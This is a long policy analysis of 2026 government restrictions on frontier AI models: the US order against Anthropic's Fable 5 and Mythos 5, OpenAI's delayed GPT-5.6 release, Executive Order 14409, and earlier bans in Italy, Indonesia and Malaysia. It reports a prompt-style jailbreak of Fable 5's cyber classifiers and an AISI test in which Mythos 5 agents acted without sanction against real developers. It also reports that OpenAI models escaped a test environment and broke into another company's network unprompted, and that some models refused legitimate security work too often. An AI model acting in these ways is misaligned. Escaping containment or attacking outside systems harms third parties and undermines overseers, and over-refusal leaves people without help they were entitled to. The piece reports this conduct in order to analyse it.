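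*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a July test by the British and American governments that shows how large the jump was. Testers gave models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. The strongest models wrote an exploit giving full control in about 20 cases. Kimi K3, a newer model than the one the signers had cited, did so in none. It still completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But in June an attacker with a Chinese model could have reproduced Amazon's demonstration without coming close to what Mythos 5 could do.

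### What one demonstration can settle

Because the demonstration was repeatable, the signers concluded that the order had no justification. That would follow if officials had been worried only about the code in Amazon's paper, but the code was also evidence that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, even if the bypass produced nothing harmful.

Amazon's researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted, which are easy for a modern model. Strong and weak models can both pass such a test, so it doesn't show how much better the strong one is. A more useful test would check whether the "fix this code" trick gets Fable 5 to complete tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not seem to have published such a test.

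Stamos pointed out that Amazon had not claimed anything so serious. Mythos can search an entire program as large as the Linux kernel for hours and then write complete exploits, and nobody had reported getting Fable 5 to do that. The lack of such reports was a good reason to doubt that a disaster was under way. But it was weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have managed by August, because Amazon's researchers had only a couple of days with the public model.

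The direct evidence on the safeguards is mixed. In one test described in Anthropic's launch announcement, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with each short offensive task, and Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of those tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. But Anthropic also disclosed that in a brief first round of testing, before the model's public release, AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, though it had not found one.

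### What defenders lost

Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, complained that statements in the letter "contradict each other", SC Media reported. There is a tension in the letter. Defenders would lose little by using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 if those models are nearly as good at security work as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are much better for defence, they are probably much better for attack too.

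Losing Fable 5 hurt security teams less than the letter implied. Its classifiers already passed cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. The signers noted that Fable 5's guardrails had been a "source of humor" among security professionals on launch day. But security teams did lose a model that was very good at general programming. Stamos thought it promising for building automated defences, such as systems that detect intrusions. AI Village stressed that many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software rely on AI to keep up with new attacks. Many of those volunteers are not American, so the order would have affected them even if Anthropic had been able to apply it only to foreigners.

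The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious for the organisations that had it. Defenders write exploits to prove that suspected flaws are real, so that engineers waste less time on false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. At that rate, even a fortnight's interruption matters. But those models included OpenAI's, which stayed available, and Korman pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos 5 anyway.

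Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". This is true of attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. It is less true of someone who wants to misuse Fable 5, because they have to open an account with Anthropic or one of its cloud partners, get past the classifiers and leave 30 days of records.

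AISI treats the delay before open models catch up as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix flaws. This supports the signers' wish to get Mythos 5 to more defenders quickly, because every lost week shortens that time. It also supports some of the government's caution, because a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would give attackers the same abilities immediately and end the preparation time.

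### The signers' interests

Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some of the signers of saying whatever was good for business. In flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, he compares their letter with an April paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that warned companies of an "AI Vulnerability Storm" and told them how to become "Mythos-ready". He found four people behind both documents: Gadi Evron, Rich Mogull, Joshua Saxe and Moussouris. He argues that presenting the model as frightening helped sell security products and training in April, and that presenting it as harmless in June helped get it back on the market.

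Many signers have money at stake. Corridor, Sophos and other companies on the list sell security products, and the best available models presumably help them build better ones. That is a reason to check the signers' claims, but they also know best what defenders need.

The two documents are easier to reconcile than Ottenheimer allows. If a danger is both serious and already widespread, companies should prepare for it, but banning one supplier's version achieves little. He anticipates this reply and calls it misleading, because the April document repeatedly named a single company's model. He has a point about the size of the change, since Mythos can hardly be the start of a new era in April and nothing special in June. On exploitation, the published tests support the April document.

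### The case for the order

No well-known security expert seems to have publicly endorsed the order as Lutnick issued it. William Wright, chief executive of Closed Door Security, came fairly close for someone outside government. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the American reaction suggested the worries about jailbreaks were real, but he still thought a ban was the wrong response. The best case for the order therefore rests largely on Anthropic's own documents and the tests.

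Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world" and warned that models of this class carry a substantial risk of helping malicious actors do serious harm. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards prevent the public from using those capabilities. AISI had made progress against the safeguards before release, and Amazon got past one of them within two days of the release. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that a second researcher also claimed a jailbreak, and that officials believed foreign adversaries could break the model if Americans could.

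The argument for the order is that hardly anyone depended on Fable 5 yet, so a pause would do little harm, whereas a universal jailbreak could do irreversible damage. On this view, officials needed only a fair chance that someone would soon find something terrible, not proof that Amazon already had.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had also warned governments about Mythos. Two days before the order, he published an essay that called the model the "emblematic example" of AI's power and risks and asked for mandatory third-party testing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the response of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research: "One reaps what one sows." Amodei was asking for a standing system of tests, not an abrupt order, but officials could reasonably take his description of the danger seriously.

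Later events made the danger look more real. In late July, AISI noticed odd data transfers during a routine test in which AI agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* identifies the model as Mythos 5 and reports that one software developer was offered malicious code and refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, and commercial users don't run Mythos 5 under those conditions. Still, the episode is a strong reason to care whether the safeguards on the related public model work.

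This case supports a short pause for Fable 5 while government testers tried to break it, but it gives much less support to the order Lutnick issued. He also took Mythos 5 away from vetted partners. The risk of a jailbreak cannot explain that, because Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for them. Only a worry about who the partners were could explain it, such as the reported concern about Chinese access. The argument for pausing in case someone finds a jailbreak also applies to every strong model, at any time. AI Village, which has spent years demonstrating that safeguards fail, said it understood Lutnick's concern but argued that no government could consistently apply a standard of perfect resistance.

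Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who favours closer scrutiny of AI, took a similar position. He told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be "warranted", but that officials lacked the clear rules and consistent standards they need.

### Whether the letter made a difference

Nothing public shows that the letter influenced Lutnick's decision to lift the order on 30 June. He based it on Anthropic's commitments, and Anthropic's account does not mention the letter. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had made a fix, while the signers had wanted them lifted because they believed there was nothing to fix. Stamos did suggest in his interview with Hendrix that officials call Anthropic's small classifier changes a victory and back down, which is close to what happened. But Sacks had already offered on 13 June, before the letter existed, to lift the order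 in return for a fix.

Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. In July she concluded in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this was "exactly what happened", since Anthropic admitted that its new classifier blocked more routine coding and debugging. She expected other American developers to make their guardrails oversensitive too, to avoid becoming the next target. Tom's Hardware points out that the fix also left Fable 5's abilities unchanged, so an attacker who finds a different wording might still get past the classifier.

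Anthropic moved some way towards the signers' position when it released Claude Opus 5 later that summer. It kept Fable 5's safeguards but allowed some work on vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, so the company was relaxing its rules only for finding flaws, the skill that had already spread.

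## Restriction by request: the limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, because the White House asked it to. Officials issued no order and cited no statute. Most of OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for the model, from 26 June to 9 July.

### What officials asked for

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the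 government had tested and approved it. A source said that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI gave its own account on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and "at their request" was starting with a few trusted partners whose participation it had reported to the government. It objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", saying this keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had agreed because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes Altman's post on X, which began with "Bad news" and explained that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

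Around 20 organisations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. They could use the family's three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, through the API and through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reported that Altman had told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In public, OpenAI said only that it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. If OpenAI dropped every name that officials disliked, the government was in effect approving each customer, but nobody has said whether officials rejected anyone.

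OpenAI's own tests partly support the government's concern. On ExploitBench, Sol did about as well as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, while producing a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete one by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level of its internal safety framework.

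The reason the hold covered Terra is less clear. OpenAI describes Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and anyone could already buy GPT-5.5. Officials may have asked OpenAI to hold all three models, or OpenAI may have found it simpler to launch them together. There may also have been a security reason, since Terra did better on one test of exploit writing when it had more time to reason.

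### A green light that nobody gave

Access was already widening internationally by 8 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. In the meantime, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had run more tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. OpenAI then said US government leaders had given it the go-ahead, and released all three models on 9 July.

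The White House rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement quoted by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally correct, but Lutnick had wanted to know that the government had approved the model, and OpenAI waited until it believed it had that approval.

On the day of the release, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and others. He did not say what the changes were, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), so nobody outside the talks can tell whether the 13 days made GPT-5.6 any safer. Anthropic, by contrast, had described the classifier it built to get Fable 5 restored.

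### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump had signed the order behind these talks on 2 June, after weeks of argument inside the administration over how strict it should be. The final version gives the government 30 days to look at a new model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, as IAPP points out. Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is about defending government networks and other important systems. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the following process.

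| Step | Who acts | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test models' cyber abilities and set a threshold | The three agencies, consulting others | The tests, which are classified, and so the threshold |
| Designate a model above the threshold a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | How a developer can contest the designation |
| Examine the model for up to 30 days | The government, if the developer offers access | What happens if officials want longer |
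| Give trusted partners early access | The developer and the government, choosing partners together | How they choose, and how long this stage lasts |
| Release the model to everyone | The developer | Whether officials have to be satisfied first |

The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on the next stage, when the partners have the model and the public does not, so a developer could follow the order and still keep a model from the public for much longer than a month. OpenAI's hold fell in this second stage.

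The threshold also depends only on cyber abilities, so a model would not meet it by being unusually good at helping someone design a pathogen.

The White House relies on the disclaimer in section 3(c), which states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but it does not ban licensing, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the 30 days or to the disclaimer.

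The order is voluntary partly because Trump could not have done much more by executive order. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory scheme that had no plausible basis in a statute.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the cyber tests secret but not the framework, and observers had expected to read it. An official replied that the government did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

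The next day, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went through the framework with officials in Washington. Sources told Axios that only participating companies will see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Chris McGuire, the former official who worked on the Biden administration's AI controls, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

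Secrecy gives the large companies an advantage. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left developers of open models out of the preview. A small developer that has not seen the rules cannot easily plan a release around them. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

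Officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI later issued a joint report with Britain, but it covered a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

Companies have kept cooperating. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. OpenAI's next big launch, GPT-6 Astra in early September, was a harder test of this cooperation because it was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" cyber level, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests. It first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT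 customers and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

Altman called the government's review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He was on stage with Lutnick, who could have restricted OpenAI's next product, so he had little incentive to criticize the review.

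No request to hold Astra back seems to be public. Its customers apparently had a shorter wait after launch than those who wanted GPT-5.6, although Astra is the more dangerous model. Perhaps the review went more smoothly, as Altman had predicted in July, or developers may now build the delay into their schedules before anyone asks. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden had suggested that developers consider doing this.

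### Why a request can bind

OpenAI could lawfully have refused the June request, but the Commerce Department had just taken Anthropic's two best models off the market. If a company expects a worldwide shutdown to cost it ten times as much as a two-week delay, it should accept the delay when it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that refusing would lead to a shutdown.

This holds even if a court would eventually find the shutdown illegal, because the company would lose sales until then. The export official Jeffrey Kessler encouraged developers to think this way when he reminded Congress of the "tools at our disposal".

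Critics with different politics therefore say the system amounts to licensing. The left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress calls the order against Anthropic an implicit threat to every later frontier model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, describes the voluntary programme as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

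Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not act only out of fear. In early June, a week before the order against Anthropic, it said it would take part in the voluntary review, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). Axios' source said that the company was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 by then. OpenAI also defended a phased release on safety grounds, since tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. It would probably have let the government examine GPT-5.6 in any case. But letting officials vet its customers was a much larger concession, and Altman's "Bad news" suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen to make it.

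### Why a court would have little to review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts generally review final decisions that have legal consequences. The White House maintains that OpenAI chose when to release GPT-5.6, and OpenAI also described its decision as voluntary. A judge would have no letter to cancel and no administrative record to search for the government's reasons. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin at least had Hegseth's post on X to interpret.

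A customer left off the list would have an even weaker case, because it would first have to prove that the government, not OpenAI, had excluded it. OpenAI has the best evidence, but it will need officials' goodwill for its next model and has little reason to sue once it can sell GPT-5.6.

Informal pressure can still be unlawful. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech that the government dislikes. To rely on *Vullo*, a developer would have to show that officials threatened it and that their aim was to punish or suppress speech. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI, and after what had happened to Anthropic, officials did not need to make a threat.

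### The case for asking first

Voluntary review is much faster to set up than a statute. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, supports a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which developers would show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The proposal needs no new law, and CAISI already has experience because OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test their models since 2024.

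The request was also less disruptive than the order of 12 June, because OpenAI's customers kept all the models they already had. OpenAI could add partners week by week as testing went on. If officials are going to intervene, most developers would surely prefer a request like this one.

The argument from secrecy is only partly convincing. A published list of the exact cyber tasks that trigger a review might help an adversary, or help a developer train a model to stay just below the line. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that export rules have published thresholds for decades, such as encryption key lengths, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Secrecy is also a poor reason to have no deadline. De Mooy proposes letting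 a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government names a legal power to stop the release and explains its reasons in writing. This would preserve most of the speed of the current process and give a court a written explanation to review.

The James Madison Institute opposes mandatory regulation because it thinks any choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". An unwritten system has the same weakness. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart. There is no sign that anything like this has happened, but without published criteria or a published list of partners, outsiders would find it harder to detect than under written rules.

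### The senators' letter

In their 3 August letter to the administration, published by Senator Schiff's office, the five senators stressed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into another company's network without being told to. Forlini identifies that company as Hugging Face. The senators said it then had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work. They were not asking the administration to leave AI companies alone, but developers could make such refusals more common by tightening their safeguards to please officials.

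The senators asked six senior officials nine questions. The officials included Lutnick, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The senators asked what public standards the administration uses to decide that a model is too risky, and how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an unacceptable ability. They wanted the administration to treat developers with comparable models alike. They also asked what notice a company gets, how it can present evidence and appeal, how long a decision takes, and whether independent experts could take part in the testing.

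The senators' seventh question, about the legal basis for demanding changes to a model, covers demands made "formally or informally". They also wanted to know how officials record such demands under federal records and freedom of information laws. If officials requested Altman's "many changes" by phone or in meetings, for example, and nobody wrote the requests down, journalists and courts could not later find out what they were.

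In their letter, the five senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, which meant by early September. No reply appears to be public. The senators are all Democrats, and their party did not control the Senate, so they could not compel one.

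## How other governments have blocked AI services

Other governments took AI services away from existing users before the US did. Italy did so in March 2023, three years before the orders against Anthropic, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did so in January 2026. Italy objected to how companies handled personal data, and the three Asian governments objected to the images a chatbot would generate, but none of them argued that the model was too capable.

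Each of these orders covered people in one country, and a company can usually tell a user's country from their internet address. OpenAI could therefore block users in Italy and keep serving everyone else. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also depended on users' nationality, which the company could not check.

| Block | Legal basis | Notice | Duration | What the government wanted | Ways round it |
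|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | None known | About four weeks | Privacy notices, opt-outs, an age check | VPN or Tor |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | EU data protection law | Questions two days earlier | Still in force in March 2026 | No conditions for return | Website still open on the day of the order; downloadable weights |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Two formal notices over eight days | 12 days | Safeguards against illegal images | VPN or a changed network setting |
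| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Apparently an earlier request to explain | Three weeks | Written commitments from X | VPN |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began an investigation. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and Article 58 lets it order companies to limit or stop their use of personal data.

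Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, lists four concerns besides the bug. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data, and it seemed to have no legal ground for training models on it. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13.

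On 30 March, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order telling OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI complied by blocking Italian users itself. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect on receipt, and OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. The Garante sent its first questions about how ChatGPT worked on 4 April, after the block had begun, and its board ratified the order on 8 April.

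The two sides then moved quickly. OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke to the board by video on 5 April, and it asked the Garante in writing to lift the order. On 11 April the board set nine conditions, published in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the block as soon as OpenAI had met the first seven, which came down to these demands:

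- Publish a notice explaining how OpenAI trains its models on personal data, and show it to people in Italy before they sign up or return.
- Let people in Italy object to this use of their data, even if they have never used ChatGPT.
- Let people have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction is technically impossible.
- Stop citing the user's contract as the legal ground for training on conversations, and rely on consent or the company's "legitimate interest" instead.
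- Ask every user in Italy for their age.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and start proper age verification by 30 September.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) covered the service's return the same day. Some of the changes were limited. A child could get past the age check by typing a false date of birth, and OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements and offered a form and an email address in the meantime.

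Even so, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with the privacy notice, the opt-out and the age checks, and argues that OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily. OpenAI also had a written list of what it had to do, which Anthropic lacked in June 2026.

During those four weeks, Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or Tor, which hides the user's address. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that use of such tools rose significantly. They also compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They attribute this pattern to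 the time people took to find a way around the block.

The size of that drop is uncertain. *Beyond Code* (2025), using a different measure of productivity, estimates a fall of only 8.7 per cent just after the ban. The studies also do not show which programmers used a VPN, because they rely on figures for Italian internet users in general. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) describes the ban as relatively easy to get around, but notes that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their machines. People at work may therefore have lost access for longer than people at home.

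### The fine and the Rome judgment

The information campaign led to a longer dispute. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two newspapers. On 18 May the Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to run the required campaign and for several other breaches, including not reporting the March data leak to the regulator. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The company went to court.

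Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's ordinary court, annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU normally answers to that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened penalty proceedings. The Garante referred the breaches it thought were continuing to Ireland and kept those it thought were over. Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante should have handed over everything, because it had not yet made a final decision when OpenAI acquired its European base.

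*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article for the European Law Blog, argues that this leaves a gap because the judge did not explain how Ireland could punish conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an office there. A company might therefore escape a fine by opening an office after the breach. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) presumes that the Irish regulator will take up the case. That would make the gap smaller than the European Law Blog article suggests, but Ireland does not seem to have announced a decision. The Garante was still considering an appeal in March, and no appeal appears to be public.

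The judgment does not stop Italy from blocking a chatbot again, because OpenAI challenged only the fine and the campaign. Colla noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures. These can last up to three months, and the 2023 block lasted one month.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Garante was quicker and stricter with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot millions of people downloaded in January 2025. It sent the company questions on 28 January and blocked the service on 30 January.

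DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The last claim was weak, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians could still use DeepSeek's website. The authority, Garante Privacy, called the reply entirely insufficient in its press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

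The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), cites several breaches. DeepSeek had a privacy policy only in English, did not give a legal ground for each use of personal data, stored the data in China without the safeguards EU law requires, and had appointed no representative in the EU. It had also failed to cooperate with the authority. The Garante called the limitation "definitive" and set no conditions for a return, though it kept investigating. DeepSeek could have appealed to an Italian court within 60 days, but no appeal seems to be public.

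The Garante addressed its order to DeepSeek, not to Italian internet providers. On the day of the order, people who already had accounts could still use the website. DeepSeek faces criminal penalties and fines if it disobeys the order, but an Italian authority would have trouble enforcing either against a company with no staff or office in the EU. The Cross-Border Data Forum nevertheless described the service in March 2026 as "effectively excluded from the Italian market".

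DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so an Italian company can run the model on its own servers. The order doesn't obviously cover this, because DeepSeek then processes nobody's data. That is acceptable to a privacy regulator, but a government worried about the model's capabilities would gain almost nothing from such an order.

### Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and is also available on his social network, X. Around the start of 2026, users were getting it to edit photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia became the first country to cut off access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

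Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards against illegal content, including obscene material prohibited online by Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. X answered both, but the regulator found that it relied mainly on users to report bad images and had not dealt with risks in Grok's design, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* reports that the communications minister told Parliament the MCMC then directed internet providers to block Grok's website and app.

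Indonesia blocked Grok under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* reports that the ministry "again" asked X for an explanation when it imposed the block, which suggests it had asked before. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reports that the minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights".

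While the blocks were in force, X stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis and similar clothing. LexisNexis reports that X also limited image creation through that account to paying subscribers and promised to block such images wherever they are illegal. X was also under investigation in Europe and elsewhere by then, so it is impossible to say how much the two blocks contributed to these changes.

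Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after X gave assurances at a meeting. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that X "has confirmed" the safeguards, which is an assurance from X, not a test result. Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, after X described its measures in a letter, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reported that the ministry said it could review that decision at any time. RSIS (2026), a Singapore policy institute, describes the blocks as "conditional and corrective", and they did end after X made promises.

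Users easily got around the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia. Internet providers mostly blocked Grok through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Anyone could switch to another directory or use a VPN, as eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* explains. Grok's account on X also kept replying to users because neither country had blocked X. The blocks mostly put pressure on the company and did little to stop determined users from making such images.

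Britain was investigating X over the same images but could not have blocked it so quickly. Ofcom, the British regulator, has to ask a court for a blocking order, and the court must find the order appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm.

### DeepSeek on government devices

Many more governments restricted DeepSeek only for their own staff. Texas banned it from state-issued devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. Taiwan told public bodies to stop using it, and on 4 February Australia ordered federal agencies to remove it from their systems. Several South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers, and the Czech government banned it from public administration in July.

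Officials were mainly worried that DeepSeek would store government information in China, where the law requires companies to help the intelligence services. They needed no special AI law, because a government, like any employer, can decide what runs on equipment it owns. For the same reason, DeepSeek generally got no hearing, and most of the bans have no end date. The bans are easy to enforce on managed laptops but don't stop civil servants from opening DeepSeek on their private phones. The February 2026 measures against Anthropic also began with the government's own use, but they extended to contractors' work.

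South Korea's privacy regulator went further than a device ban but not as far as Italy's order. In February 2025 DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads of its app there, while existing users kept their access. The company appointed a local representative and rewrote its privacy policy, and the app returned to the app stores on 28 April. Italy's ban has lasted much longer, probably because DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it.

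### How China controls access

China rarely has to withdraw a chatbot, because it decides beforehand which ones the public may use. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) contrasts this with the order against Anthropic, noting that China blocks the most capable Western models and generally has restrictions built into domestic ones before release.

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. This covers practically any public chatbot. The process is officially a filing, but in practice it is a licence, because a company cannot open its service to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing. The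 administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that uses a model only internally does not need to file.

Under a technical standard from 2024, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment and has people check a sample of the training data. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Most of the listed risks concern politics, discrimination, and business or personal rights. Officials would learn little from the standard about whether a model can break into a computer network, which was the American worry about Fable 5.

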